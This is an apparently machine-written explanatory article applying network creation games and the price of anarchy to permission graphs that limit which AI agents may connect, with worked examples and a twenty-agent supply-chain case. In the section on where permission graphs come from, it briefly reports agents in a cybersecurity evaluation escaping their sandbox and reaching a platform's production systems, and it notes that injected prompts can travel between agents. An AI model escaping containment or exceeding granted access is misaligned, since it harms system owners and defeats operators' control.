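# Does restricting which links AI agents may form make selfish multi-agent systems less efficient?

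## Background: link-building games, permitted links and the price of anarchy

A network creation game is a model from game theory in which each player buys links to other players, aiming to be close to all of them while paying for as few links as possible. The network results from these separate purchases, without a central planner. Computer scientists adopted these games to study the Internet, which many independent firms built link by link. The model can also describe AI agents that open channels to one another at some expense. People who run such agents often restrict which agents each one may contact, for security or to save money. The question is how these restrictions affect efficiency, measured by how much more the group can spend than necessary when its agents choose selfishly among the permitted links.

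### The basic game

Most later work builds on the version of the game that Fabrikant, Luthra and colleagues (2003) introduced in *On a network creation game*. Each of n players chooses a set of other players and buys a link to each one, at the same price α per link. The game is unilateral because one player can buy a link alone; in a bilateral game, both ends must agree and pay. Links run in both directions, and every player can use them freely, whoever paid, as Graham, Hamilton and colleagues (2016) note in *Anarchy Is Free in Network Creation*.

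The distance d(i, j) between two players is the number of links on the shortest path between them, or infinity if there is no path. A player i who buys kᵢ links bears the cost

cost of i = α·kᵢ + (sum of d(i, j) over all other players j).

This is the sum-distance game. The link price α is measured in steps of distance. At α = 4, a player gains from buying a link if it reduces their total distance to the other players by more than four steps, for instance by one step to each of five players.

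The social cost is the sum of all the players' costs. It counts each link once and the distance between each pair of players twice, once for each player. Two players could both buy the same link, but either would do better by dropping it, so every link in a stable network has a single owner. The social cost includes only links and distances, so if banning a link prevents a data leak, that benefit has to be considered separately.

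A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player can lower its own cost by changing only its own links, even if it drops several and buys several others in a single move. In a star, for example, one hub has bought a link to every other player. The hub cannot gain by dropping a link, because that would cut a player off and make the hub's cost infinite. An outer player who buys k extra links pays kα and comes one step closer to k players, which saves k. So the star is an equilibrium whenever α is at least 1.

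*Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) proposed measuring the inefficiency caused by selfishness with the price of anarchy, which is the social cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest social cost that any choice of links could achieve. A value of 1 means that even the worst stable network has the lowest possible social cost, and a value of 3 means that it has three times that cost. A planner with full control would build the lowest-cost network, which need not be stable.

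### The star and the complete network

Two networks serve as reference points when every pair may link. The star has n−1 links. Its hub is one step from each of the n−1 outer players, and each outer player is one step from the hub and two steps from the other n−2. The distances therefore sum to (n−1) + (n−1)(2n−3), which is 2(n−1)², and

social cost of the star = α(n−1) + 2(n−1)².

In the complete network every pair has a link, so there are n(n−1)/2 links and all distances are 1:

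social cost of the complete network = αn(n−1)/2 + n(n−1).

The cost of the complete network minus the cost of the star is (n−1)(n−2)(α−2)/2. For any number of players above two, the costs are equal at α = 2, the complete network is cheaper when α is lower, and the star is cheaper when α is higher. With ten players and α = 4, the star costs 198 (36 for links and 162 for distance), and the complete network costs 270 (180 for links and 90 for distance).

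Could some third network beat both? A short proof in the lecture slides *Local Connection Game* (2024) rules it out. Take any connected network with m links. The m linked pairs are at distance 1 and every other pair is at distance 2 or more. Counting each pair from both ends, the social cost is at least

αm + 2m + 2(n(n−1) − 2m) = (α−2)m + 2n(n−1).

If α is above 2, this bound is lowest when m is n−1, the minimum for a connected network. If α is below 2, it is lowest when m is as large as possible. The star and the complete network meet the bound exactly, because neither contains a distance greater than 2. The change happens at α = 2 because adding a link to the star costs α and saves two steps, one for the player at each end.

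The buyer, however, gets only one of those two steps, so a stable network can be worse than the best one. Suppose there are ten players and α = 1.5. If two players were three or more steps apart, either would gain by linking to the other, paying 1.5 to save at least 2. No distance in an equilibrium therefore exceeds 2, and the formula above gives the exact social cost, 180 − 0.5m. The worst equilibrium is the star, which has the fewest links and a social cost of 175.5. The best network is the complete network, at 157.5. The price of anarchy is 175.5 ÷ 157.5, or about 1.11. An outer player in the star won't buy a link to another outer player because it would pay 1.5 and save only 1 itself, even though the link would save the group 2.

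### Counting only the farthest player

In the max-distance game, a player's cost is the price of its links plus its distance to the farthest player. *The Price of Anarchy in Network Creation Games* (Demaine, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2012) defines both this game and the sum-distance game. It describes the max-distance game as capturing the worst case of routing and the sum-distance game as capturing the average. Dividing a player's sum of distances by n turns it into an average, but the link price must then be divided by n too. For ten players at α = 4, a star costs 55 in the max-distance game: 36 for links, 1 for the hub and 2 for each of the nine outer players.

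The same α means different things in the two games, so results for one do not automatically carry over to the other. In the sum-distance game, a link can bring its buyer closer to many players at once, and every step saved counts. In the max-distance game, a link helps its buyer only if it shortens the buyer's longest distance, and one link may not do that if several players are equally far away. For α = 1, *The price of anarchy in the max-distance network creation game* (Schlegel, 2026) constructs equilibria whose price of anarchy grows without limit even though every pair may link. It is still open whether anything similar happens in the sum-distance game.

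### Permitted links: the host graph

In the games described so far, any player could link to any other. In *The Price of Anarchy in Cooperative Network Creation Games*, Demaine, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2009) added a host graph, the set of links that players are allowed to build. A player may buy links only to its neighbours in the host graph, and the rest of the game is unchanged. Equivalently, a permitted link costs α and a forbidden one costs infinity. If the host graph is complete, the game is the same as the original. When the players are AI agents, the host graph is the permission graph, the record of which agents may connect to which.

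The denominator of the price of anarchy changes with the rules on which links are permitted. In the work on host graphs, it is the cost of the cheapest network that uses only permitted links. *Cooperation in Bilateral Generalized Network Creation* (Gawendowicz, Lenzner and Weyand, 2025) keeps this convention and defines the social optimum as the cheapest subgraph of the host graph. This makes sense for isolating the effect of selfishness, because players aren't blamed for not building links they could not build. The optimum is harder to compute on a general host graph. Demaine and colleagues observe that it is no longer simply a complete network or a star, because the host graph may contain neither.

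Restricted games may also lack an equilibrium, or players may never reach one. Bilò, Gualà and colleagues (2014) studied the max-distance version in *The Max-Distance Network Creation Game on General Host Graphs*. They left open whether every host graph has an equilibrium, but showed that players who keep making improving moves may never settle. In their example, one player drops a link, a second responds by swapping one of its own, and the first buys its link back. These moves repeat around a ring until the network returns to its starting state. The price of anarchy describes only the states in which the agents could come to rest, so it does not show whether they will reach one.

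### Splitting the loss in two

Someone who writes permission rules needs to know what the agents may end up paying compared with the best network that was possible before the rules. The price of anarchy under the restriction gives only part of that. The whole of it is a product:

**worst restricted equilibrium ÷ best unrestricted network = price of anarchy under the restriction × (best restricted network ÷ best unrestricted network)**

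This holds by arithmetic, because the cost of the best restricted network appears in one denominator and one numerator and cancels. The first factor is the loss from selfishness within the rules. The second is the loss the rules would cause even if the agents cooperated perfectly. It is at least 1, because every network the rules allow is also available without them.

Ten agents in a line show how much the two factors can differ. Each agent may link only to the agents directly before and after it, and α is 4 in the sum-distance game. Connecting everyone takes all nine permitted links, so there is exactly one connected network. It is stable because dropping a link would split the group and no other links are permitted. It is therefore both the worst equilibrium and the best permitted network, so the price of anarchy is 1. Nine pairs of agents are one step apart, eight pairs are two steps apart,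 and so on down to one pair nine steps apart. These distances add up to 165, or 330 when each pair is counted from both ends. Adding 36 for the links gives a total cost of 366, against 198 for the star. The product of the two factors is 1 × 1.85, so all of the loss comes from the rule.

This example depends on counting only connected networks as equilibria, as Bilò and colleagues do. Otherwise the empty network on the line would also be an equilibrium, because no agent could connect the whole group alone and each would have an infinite cost whatever it did. The problem does not arise on a complete host graph, where any one agent can link to all the others. Bilò and colleagues justify the restriction by supposing that the agents start from a connected network, or by adjusting the cost function so that agents have a reason to connect. An operator who starts agents with no links cannot rely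 on the first justification.

Nine permitted links can be enough to allow the best network. Suppose the rules allow a different nine links, those between one hub agent and each of the others. Again only one connected network is possible and the price of anarchy is 1, but this network is the star, which costs 198. More generally, if α is at least 2 and some agent may link to all the others, the restriction still permits the best network and the second factor is exactly 1.

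A ring has one more permitted link than the line, which gives the agents a real choice. With all ten links in place, each agent's distances sum to 25. Removing one link turns the ring into a line, in which each end agent's distances sum to 45. Closing the ring would reduce an end agent's total by 20, so it adds the link at α = 4 but not at α = 40. The link would reduce the group's total by 80, so at α = 40 the open ring is stable but wasteful, and both factors exceed 1.

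| Permitted links (ten agents) | α | Worst equilibrium | Best permitted network | Star | Price of anarchy | Best permitted ÷ star | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub to each other agent | 4 | 198 | 198 | 198 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Line | 4 | 366 | 366 | 198 | 1 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Ring | 4 | 290 | 290 | 198 | 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Ring | 40 | 690 | 650 | 522 | 1.06 | 1.25 | 1.32 |

The price of anarchy can rise while the agents' costs fall. When the ten agents are restricted to the line and α is 1.5, their total cost is 343.5 and the price of anarchy is 1. Lifting the restriction raises the price of anarchy to 1.11, as computed above, but lowers the total cost of the worst equilibrium to 175.5, about half of what it was. If tightening the rules raises the price of anarchy, the worst equilibrium must have a higher total cost than before, because tightening cannot lower the cost of the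 best permitted network. If tightening lowers the price of anarchy, the cost of the worst equilibrium may have risen or fallen.

### Reading the growth bounds

Most theorems about these games state how a quantity grows with the number of players, n, and leave out constant factors. A quantity is O(n²) if, for large n, it is at most some fixed multiple of n², Ω(n²) if it is at least some fixed positive multiple of n², and Θ(n²) if both hold. With α fixed, the star's social cost is Θ(n²) and the line's is Θ(n³), because the line's distances sum to n(n²−1)/3. The line's social cost is therefore higher by a factor of Θ(n). At α = 4, that factor is 1.85 for ten agents and 16.7 for a hundred, while the price of anarchy is 1 in both cases.

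Because these bounds omit constants, a price of anarchy of O(√n) describes how the worst loss scales with the number of agents, n, but not how large it is for a deployment of ten. Many of the bounds are also for the worst host graph in a whole family. Gawendowicz and colleagues, for example, define the price of anarchy as the maximum over all host graphs with n players. The price of anarchy for a particular permission graph may be far lower. Bilò and colleagues proved that in the max-distance game, a host graph with n−1+h links, h more than the minimum needed to connect everyone, has a price of anarchy of O(h+1). A line has h = 0 and a ring has h = 1. With so few spare links, selfish agents have little room to choose badly, though the best network they can form may already be poor.

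## Describing an agent deployment as a link-building game

The theorems about network creation games apply to a deployment only if its agents, channels and costs behave like the model's players, links and distances. An operator has to decide what counts as a player, a link and a distance in the deployment, and a wrong decision usually shows up in the system's logs.

### Who the players are

In a link-building game, each player decides which links to buy and bears the resulting cost. In many deployments, agents do neither. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building multi-agent applications, the developer writes the agent hierarchy into the program. According to Google's *Multi-Agent Systems in ADK*, each agent has at most one parent, and assigning a second raises an error. If the developer has fixed every link, nobody chooses links selfishly, so the price of anarchy does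 not apply and the operator only needs to compare the fixed network with the alternatives. A deployment is a link-building game only when agents decide at run time which peers to register with or keep a channel open to.

Selfishness is the natural assumption when agents have different owners and separate accounts. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, study markets in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The winner collects a reward that depends on the quality of its answer, and pays its bid and its running costs. An agent in such a market has no reason to pay for a channel that mainly helps a competitor. (The price of anarchy in that paper is the welfare at equilibrium divided by the best achievable welfare, so losses push it below 1, where in link-building games they push it above 1.)

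Agents with a single owner may share a goal instead. They would then build any link that saves the group more than α and end up with the best network the rules allow. The price of anarchy would be 1, and all the remaining loss would come from the rules. But having a single owner does not guarantee a shared goal. If the operator scores each agent on its own completion time or gives each its own token budget, an agent does better by leaving helpful links for others to build.

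Cooperative agents, unlike selfish ones, build links that save the group more than they cost but save the buyer less than they cost, such as a link between two outer players of the star at α = 1.5. So if agents in the logs regularly build channels that mostly shorten other agents' routes, the selfish model will overestimate the loss.

### What counts as a link

Operators grant agents access to other agents and to tools, such as databases, calendars and code repositories. Only access to other agents fits the model directly. A tool has no interests and builds no links, whereas the theorems assume that every node is a player who wants to reach all the others.

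Treating tools as players can distort the result badly, because it counts each tool's distances to other nodes, which burden no one in the real system. Suppose ten agents use 30 tools, and one agent is the hub of a star that contains all 40. The distances in this star sum to 2 × 39², or 3,042. The tools' distances account for 2,310 of that, about three quarters, and most of this comes from their distances to one another.

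Papers on agent security define permission graphs more broadly than the game does. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a "source permission graph" whose nodes are users, system processes, tools, files and the agent itself. An edge from one node to another means the first may access or influence the second. For instance, a user has an edge to their own calendar but not to someone else's. To turn this graph into a host graph, an operator would keep only the agent nodes and the edges between them.

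*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) comes closer to the game because it includes a set of agent pairs that can communicate directly. Parisel treats each of these channels as two-way, like a link in the game, even if one agent only delegates work to the other, because returned content or an injected prompt can influence the agent that delegated the work.

Parisel also counts two agents as meeting when one can write to a resource that the other can read, so a tool grant can act as a link between agents. In ADK, for example, agents in the same session share a state, where one can leave a result for another to pick up. The model should include the links that such a shared store provides. Otherwise, the agents will buy fewer channels than it predicts, because they already have a free route. Other tool grants can stay outside the game as a fixed cost of running each agent.

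### Where the permission graph comes from

Agents commonly connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and can connect to one another through Agent2Agent (A2A), which reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Neither protocol supplies a central list of who may connect to whom. According to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents, A2A requires each agent to check authorization on every operation and lets it publish the permissions that each of its skills requires, but leaves the authorization rules to the agent. In an early version of the A2A specification, a server must authenticate every request, but clients obtain their credentials outside the protocol. An operator therefore has to assemble the permission graph from many separate settings.

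These settings can be finer for tools than for agents. An MCP request includes the tool's name, so a policy can allow one tool on a server and deny another. AGNTCY's policies do this, with an optional flag that requires human approval. An A2A request does not include the name of the skill it invokes, so the receiving agent has to infer the skill from the message. Without a skill name to check, a policy between two agents in practice allows or denies the whole channel, and a host graph is equally coarse.

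Permissions can also change during a task. The Model Context Protocol (2025) authorization specification recommends that servers indicate which scopes, or named permissions, a resource requires, so that clients do not request more than they need. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) moved authorization closer to OAuth and OpenID Connect, two widely used standards for delegated access and login. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it also clarifies how a client can request more privileges during a task while keeping the scopes it requested earlier. An A2A agent can also pause a task to ask for authorization. If an agent can usually obtain a connection by asking, the game should assign that link a high cost rather than forbid it.

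Products differ in the graphs their settings can produce. In the agent platform OpenClaw, agents may contact one another by default, so the permission graph starts out complete. OpenClaw's *Configuration — cross-agent, session, and subagent tools* describes a list that restricts this contact. The list must include both requesters and targets, and any two agents on it may communicate, so it can describe a fully connected subgroup but not a hub with spokes. If an operator empties the list, the policy reverts to allowing all agents. OpenClaw uses a separate list to control which agents an agent may start as helpers, and by default that list contains only the requesting agent.

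Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can produce a hub. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a coordinating agent can start only the types of subagent listed in its definition. Claude Code applies this list only to the main agent. If a subagent has permission to start others, Claude Code ignores any list of types in that subagent's definition.

ADK's parent-child links form a tree. If agents may transfer work only along these links, they can form only one connected network, and any loss of efficiency comes from the rule, as in the line of ten agents. Developers can also allow transfers between siblings, which gives the agents some choice. Google Cloud's *Handoff rules* describes conditions on transfers between parent and child agents, such as requiring that the user has logged in. These conditions make the permission graph depend on the state of the conversation.

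The written rules may not match what agents can do. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, of which about 41% exposed tools without authentication. It also notes that a signed A2A agent card establishes who an agent claims to be but does not limit the authority that another agent passes to it. Agents may also break through a restriction. AGNTCY describes an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents exploited an unknown flaw to escape their sandbox and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The host graph should contain the links that agents can form, so an operator should attempt real connections as well as read the settings.

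### What the link price stands for

The link price α is the fixed cost of a link, however much traffic it carries. It can be substantial between organisations, because someone has to register the calling agent with the partner's authorization server, exchange a secret and manage it over time. AGNTCY points out that this has to be done for each agent with each partner. A draft standard called Client ID Metadata Documents would lower α by letting an agent identify itself through a web address its owner controls, without prior registration. Monitoring also adds to α. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) use the number of links as a stand-in for the cost of enforcing security, since someone has to watch each one.

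Costs that recur with every message, such as tokens and fees per call, count toward distance in the model, and so do many human approvals. When AGNTCY's policy requires approval for a call, the call halts until a person responds to a notification. Under A2A, agents are not allowed to assume that an approval covers later messages on the same task unless the agent's implementation, the issuer of the credential or an extension provides for it. Such a channel is easy to open but burdensome to use, which the model can represent only by making the link longer than one step.

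To express the link price in steps, divide two amounts of money:

α = (monthly cost of one link) ÷ (monthly cost of being one step farther from one peer).

If a link costs $30 a month and a step costs $5, α is 6. The cost of a step depends on traffic, so if agents exchange twice as many messages, it doubles to $10 and α falls to 3, even though a link still costs $30. An operator who measured α during a low-traffic pilot will overestimate it for a busier deployment.

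The price influences an agent's choices only if the agent bears it. If a security team reviews every new channel but charges nothing to the agent's budget, the agent will behave as if α were close to zero and open far more channels than the model predicts at the true price. The social cost should still include the true price, because the organisation pays it. The basic game also gives every link the same price, which is unrealistic when some channels stay inside one firm and others cross to a partner. Finally, the game lets one agent open a link alone, but in a deployment the receiving agent may have to accept the caller first, which is closer to a bilateral link.

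### What distance stands for

Distance represents whatever gets worse when a message passes through other agents. Each relay adds delay, uses tokens and may lose information. A Claude Code subagent works in its own context window and returns only a summary, so a message that passes through two of them arrives as a summary of a summary. Anthropic recommends subagents partly because they keep search results and logs out of the main conversation, so distance can help when the recipient does not need the details.

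The model also assumes that every agent forwards messages for all the others, but access rules may let agent A call B and B call C without letting A reach C through B. If B doesn't forward A's requests, A and C are cut off from each other, though the model counts them as two steps apart. In a star whose hub doesn't relay messages, the other agents can reach only the hub. The logs then show failed tasks where the model predicts only delays.

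Counting the sum of the distances suits routine traffic among many pairs of agents, while counting only the longest distance suits jobs that are complete only when the last agent has received the message, such as an order to stop using a leaked password. To help decide between them, an operator can check whether the completion times of past jobs follow the agents' average distances or their longest ones.

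### Does distance cost agents anything?

If agents lose nothing by being farther apart, they have no reason to form links beyond those that keep them connected, and a restriction that lengthens paths does no harm. Two studies from 2026 examine this, one using simulation and the other using language models.

Gregory and colleagues simulated information-flow control, a security method that attaches sensitivity labels to data and keeps them attached as the data moves. In their model, an agent that handles sensitive data takes on a high-sensitivity label and keeps it, even if it only relayed the data. Security rules may then block its later tool calls, including harmless ones. The researchers measured lost utility as the share of tool calls that introduce sensitive data or run under a high label.

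The researchers compared a complete network of five agents with a ring, a star, a hierarchy and five random networks of different densities. The star and the hierarchy had extra agents that only relayed messages. The tasks were 1,000 sets of 20 tool calls, some of which depended on the results of others. The researchers sampled how each task unfolded 10,000 times, for a total of 10 million runs per network. Across the nine networks, denser networks lost less, with a rank correlation of −0.96, and networks with longer average paths lost more, with a rank correlation of 0.87 when ten of the calls were sensitive.

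Gregory and colleagues also built an ideal network for each task, with a direct link between two agents whenever one needed the other's results and no other links. With four sensitive calls per task, the loss was higher than in the ideal network by about 5 percentage points in the star, 4 in the hierarchy and 3 in the ring, while the complete network matched the ideal. An operator can draw a similar graph from task logs. If that graph links only a small fraction of all pairs, the assumption that every agent needs to reach every other is wrong, and the sum of all distances overstates the loss from distance.

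The simulation included no language model and rests on the assumption that relays pick up labels. It therefore estimates how much agents lose from distance under strict labelling rules, and cannot establish that they lose anything without those rules. The correlations come from only nine networks, and density and path length tend to vary together. The results also suggest that the number of steps between agents does not fully explain the losses. Tool-using agents in different branches of the hierarchy are four steps apart and those in the star only two, yet the star lost more. A likely reason is that the star's single hub relays everything, so one sensitive message taints the route that all the agents share.

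He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, tested groups of 16 agents, all running OpenAI's open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b. Each group searched a grid for the cell with the highest hidden payoff, up to 100 points. In each of 15 rounds, every agent saw its own past results and those of its three neighbours, then picked a cell and collected its payoff. The experiment used eight fixed networks whose average path length ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 steps. Every network had 24 links, so differences in payoff could not come from the number of links.

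Two versions of the agents each played 480 games. For the default version, each extra step of average path length was associated with a loss of 0.41 points per round, well within the range of chance (p = 0.62). The other version's first prompt had one more sentence, which told it to choose its first cell at random. For this version, each extra step was associated with a loss of 1.37 points per round (p = 0.003).

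The difference seems to come from how the games began. Default agents picked the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so at first they had nothing to learn from one another. The extra sentence raised the average payoff by 9.4 points per round, while varying path length across its whole range changed the payoff by less than 3 points for any of the artificial agents. Even for the agents that started at random, path length stopped mattering by the final round, when most of them had gathered in the same area.

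Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran the original version of this experiment with human participants, and those groups also did better on networks with shorter paths. Some theory predicts the opposite for hard problems, because poorly connected people or agents keep exploring different solutions. With agents, He and colleagues found no sign of this, as path length had much the same effect on easy and hard grids. But they tested one model on one task, and the agents could not choose their links.

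The slope for agents with a random start also shows how to estimate α from an experiment. One extra step of average path length adds 15 steps to an agent's summed distance, one for each of the other agents. Each game also lasted 15 rounds, so being one step closer to one peer was worth about 1.4 points over a game. If forming a link took 14 points off an agent's score, α would be about 10. This assumes that an agent's payoff depends on its own distances in the same way that the group's payoff depends on average path length, which the experiment did not test. The slope for the default agents could be zero. If it is, no finite α describes them and the link-building game is the wrong model.

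### Twenty agents written out as a game

Suppose five firms in a supply chain each run four agents, one of which serves as the firm's gateway. The rules permit links between any two agents of the same firm and between any two gateways.

| Element | In the deployment | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 20 agents, each minimising its own costs | n = 20 |
| Links | Channels between agents; tools are private to each agent and stay outside the game | Unilateral links |
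| Permission graph | 30 pairs inside firms and 10 pairs of gateways | 40 of 190 possible pairs |
| Link price | $30 a month for review, credentials and monitoring, charged to the agent that opens the channel | α = 6 |
| Distance | Each agent sends every other agent 100 messages a month and pays 5 cents per message for each step | One step to one peer = $5 a month |
| Which distance counts | Routine orders and queries among all pairs | Sum-distance game |

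An ordinary agent needs its firm's gateway to reach 17 of the other 19 agents, counting the gateway itself. Linking to the gateway directly instead of through a colleague saves the agent at least 17 steps, and a link counts as only 6. Once two colleagues are both linked to the gateway, a link between them saves the agent that builds it only one step. In every equilibrium, each firm is therefore a star around its gateway, which also gives the group the lowest combined total of links and steps.

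A link between two firms can be worth its price to the group but not to the gateway that buys it. If two gateways are two steps apart, a direct link brings its buyer one step closer to four agents. That saves the buyer 4, which is less than the price of 6, so neither gateway buys it. The same link would save the group 32, because it shortens the route between 16 pairs of agents by one step and each pair is counted from both ends. Gateways three or more steps apart would link, because that saves the buyer at least 8. The worst equilibrium is therefore a star of gateways, with one as the hub for the other four.

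This worst equilibrium has 19 links and distances that sum to 1,082, for a social cost of 1,196, or $5,980 a month. The best permitted network has all ten gateway links. It has 25 links in total and distances that sum to 890, for a social cost of 1,040, or $5,200 a month. The price of anarchy is 1,196 ÷ 1,040, or 1.15. Without restrictions, the best network would be a star of all 20 agents, with a social cost of 836. The rules alone raise the lowest possible social cost by a factor of 1.24, and the worst equilibrium costs 1.43 times as much as the unrestricted star.

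These figures depend heavily on the modelling choices. Suppose the players are the five firms instead of the 20 agents, and each firm pays for its four agents and chooses their links. A direct link between two gateways then saves the buying firm 16 steps, four for each of its agents, at the same price of 6. The firms would build all ten gateway links, and the price of anarchy would fall from 1.15 to 1. Doubling the traffic has the same effect with the original 20 players, because α drops to 3 and a gateway then gains by buying a link that saves it 4 steps.

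In the max-distance game, where each agent counts only its distance to the farthest agent, connecting the gateways in a star is better than building all ten gateway links. The longest distances of the 20 agents add up to 71 in the star and 55 with all ten links. If a link still costs as much as six steps, the total cost is 185 for the star and 205 with all ten links. The six extra links therefore raise the group's total cost by 20, whereas in the sum-distance game they lower it by 156.

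## Setting the baseline: how efficient selfish linking is when every link is allowed

Before blaming a restriction for an inefficient network, an operator needs to know how inefficient selfish agents would be without it. When every link is allowed and one agent can buy a link alone, the inefficiency depends on the game and the link price α. In the sum-distance game, the worst equilibrium has been proven to cost at most a constant multiple of the best network at every price except those around α = n. In the max-distance game, a constant bound holds for prices above 19 and for very low prices, but at α = 1 the multiple can grow without limit as agents are added.

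### Why distant agents would link

In the sum-distance game, selfish linking is efficient or close to it when the link price α is low. If α is below 1, the complete network is the only equilibrium and also the best network. For α between 1 and 2, Graham and colleagues report that the price of anarchy is about 4/(2+α) for large n, so it is at most about 4/3. From α = 2 upwards, the star is best, and the question is how much worse an equilibrium can be.

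Fabrikant and colleagues gave the first answer, a bound of O(√α). The slides *Local Connection Game* prove it in two steps, the first of which limits how far apart two agents can be. Suppose that agents u and v are 2k or 2k+1 steps apart in an equilibrium. If u bought a link to v, its distance to v would fall by at least 2k−1, from at least 2k to 1. Its distance to the agent just before v would fall by at least 2k−3, from at least 2k−1 to 2. Over the last k agents on the path, these reductions are at least 2k−1, 2k−3, ..., 1, which add up to k². Since u has not bought the link, k² is at most α. Therefore no two agents are more than 2√α + 1 steps apart.

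The second step turns this limit on distance into a limit on cost. Let d be the longest distance in the equilibrium. The best network costs at least α(n−1) + n(n−1), because it needs n−1 links and every distance is at least 1.

- **Distances.** They sum to at most d·n(n−1), which is at most d times the cost of the best network.
- **Links that hold the network together.** At most n−1 links would split the network if removed. They cost at most α(n−1).
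- **All other links.** If a buyer drops one of these, its route to each agent that it reached through the link grows by at most 2d. The buyer keeps the link, so it must use it to reach at least α/(2d) agents. It reaches different agents through different links, so it has at most 2d(n−1)/α of them and pays at most 2d(n−1). All n buyers together pay at most 2d·n(n−1).

The three amounts add up to at most 3d times the cost of the best network. Since d is at most 2√α + 1, the price of anarchy is O(√α).

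Demaine and colleagues improved the factor 3d to d+1, which makes the bound usable for small deployments. At α = 6, the link price in the supply-chain example, k is at most 2, so no two agents are more than five steps apart. The price of anarchy is therefore at most 6 for any number of agents. If traffic doubles and α falls to 3, the bound is 4.

The two-step proof considers only changes in which an agent adds or drops one link. Finding an agent's best set of links is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly for every network, so AI agents probably won't find it. The O(√α) bound still applies to them as long as no agent can lower its cost by adding or dropping a single link.

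### Constant bounds at low prices

A bound of O(√α) still allows the loss to grow if α grows with the number of agents, n. Demaine and colleagues proved that the loss stays below a constant for every α below n^(1−ε), where ε is any fixed positive number. They did this by counting the agents within a given number of steps of each agent.

Suppose every agent has more than Y agents within k steps. For any agent u, we can group the agents exactly 2k+3 steps away into clusters whose centres are more than 2k steps apart. A link from u to a centre would bring u at least two steps closer to every agent it reaches through that cluster, so it can reach at most α/2 agents through each cluster. If at least half of all agents are farther than 2k+3 steps from u, there are at least n/α clusters. Each centre has more than Y agents within k steps, and these groups don't overlap, so u has more than Y·n/α agents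 within 3k+3 steps.

Roughly tripling the radius therefore multiplies the number of agents within reach by n/α. When α is below n^(1−ε), this factor is more than n^ε, so about 1/ε rounds of tripling reach half of the agents. The remaining agents cannot be much farther away, because otherwise they would benefit from linking to this large group. The longest distance then depends on ε but not on n.

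The constant can be large. The bound is 4.667 × 3^(1/ε) + 8, with 1/ε rounded up, which equals 134 for α up to n^(2/3) and about 276,000 for α up to n^0.9. In the second case, the bound from the longest distance is lower until there are hundreds of billions of agents. The constants are much smaller at lower link prices. Demaine and colleagues proved a bound of 6 for α below √(n/2) and 4 for α below the cube root of n/2. At α = 6, the bound of 6 applies with more than 72 agents and the bound of 4 with more than 432.

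If α stays fixed while n grows, the result depends on whether α is a whole number. Graham and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy tends to 1 for any non-integer α above 2. This is the strongest support for the premise that unrestricted selfish linking is nearly efficient, but their explicit bound shrinks so slowly that, at α = 6.5, it falls below 2 only with more than 10¹⁷ agents.

For whole-number link prices α, Graham and colleagues describe equilibria whose cost exceeds the optimum by a factor that approaches 3/2 − 3/(4α). Each equilibrium has a fully linked core, and each core agent also buys links to α−1 outer agents. At α = 6, a core of three has five outer agents attached to each core agent, for 18 agents in all. This network has 18 links and its distances sum to 726, so it costs 834, while a star of 18 agents costs 680. The price of anarchy is therefore at least 834/680, or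 about 1.23.

This network is stable at α = 6 only because two kinds of change leave an agent's total cost the same. A core agent that drops a link to another core agent saves 6 in link costs but moves one step farther from six agents. An outer agent that links to a second core agent adds 6 in link costs but moves one step closer to six agents. Core agents would start dropping links at α = 6.1, and outer agents would start adding them at α = 5.9.

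### High prices and the tree conjecture

When links are expensive, agents tend to form trees, which are connected networks without cycles. Any tree on n agents has n−1 links, the same as a star, so it can cost more than a star only because its distances are longer. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that a tree equilibrium costs at most five times as much as the star. Nearly all the equilibria they found were trees, so they conjectured that all equilibria are trees above some constant link price.

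Albers, Eilts and colleagues disproved this in *On Nash Equilibria for a Network Creation Game* with a network based on finite geometry. It has one agent for each point and one for each line of a finite plane. Links join each point to the lines that contain it, and parallel lines to one another. For α above 1 and up to about √(n/2), this network is an equilibrium with many cycles, and any agent that changes its links ends up strictly worse off.

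But the counterexample does not show that selfish linking is inefficient. No two agents in the network are more than two steps apart. Even at the top of that price range, where its extra links cost the most, a large network of this kind costs only about 1.19 times as much as a star.

The conjecture is now that every equilibrium is a tree when the link price α is above n. This threshold could not be much lower, because there is an equilibrium with a cycle at α = n−3. Albers and colleagues proved that every equilibrium is a tree when α is at least about 12n log n, and that the price of anarchy there is at most 1.5. Later papers lowered the proven threshold to 273n, 65n, 17n, 4n−13 and 3n−3. *One n Remains to Settle the Tree Conjecture* (Dippel and Vetta, 2023) lowered it to 2n, so the conjecture remains open only for prices from n to 2n.

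Part of their argument shows why high link prices rule out short cycles. Suppose the shortest cycle in an equilibrium has L links. When α is above 2(n−1), each agent on the cycle has bought exactly one of its links. At least one of these agents needs its link for its shortest routes to at most half of all agents. If it dropped the link, each of those routes would grow by at most L−2 steps, because the rest of the cycle provides a detour. The agent keeps the link, so its price α can't exceed the total added distance, which is at most (L−2)n/2. If α is above 2n, every cycle therefore has at least seven links. Dippel and Vetta then show that longer cycles would also give some agent a better choice of links.

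In the twenty-agent supply chain, where a step costs $5 a month, α = 2n corresponds to a link price of $200 a month. If the operator allowed every link and the price were above $200, every equilibrium would be a tree costing at most five times as much as the star.

### The gap around α = n

The price of anarchy can be constant even if some equilibria are not trees. In *On the Price of Anarchy for High-Price Links*, Àlvarez and Messegué (2019) proved that it is constant for any α above (1+ε)n. They showed that if an equilibrium at these prices contains cycles, each part of the network that stays connected when any one agent leaves has at most a constant number of agents, so these parts cannot add much to the distances.

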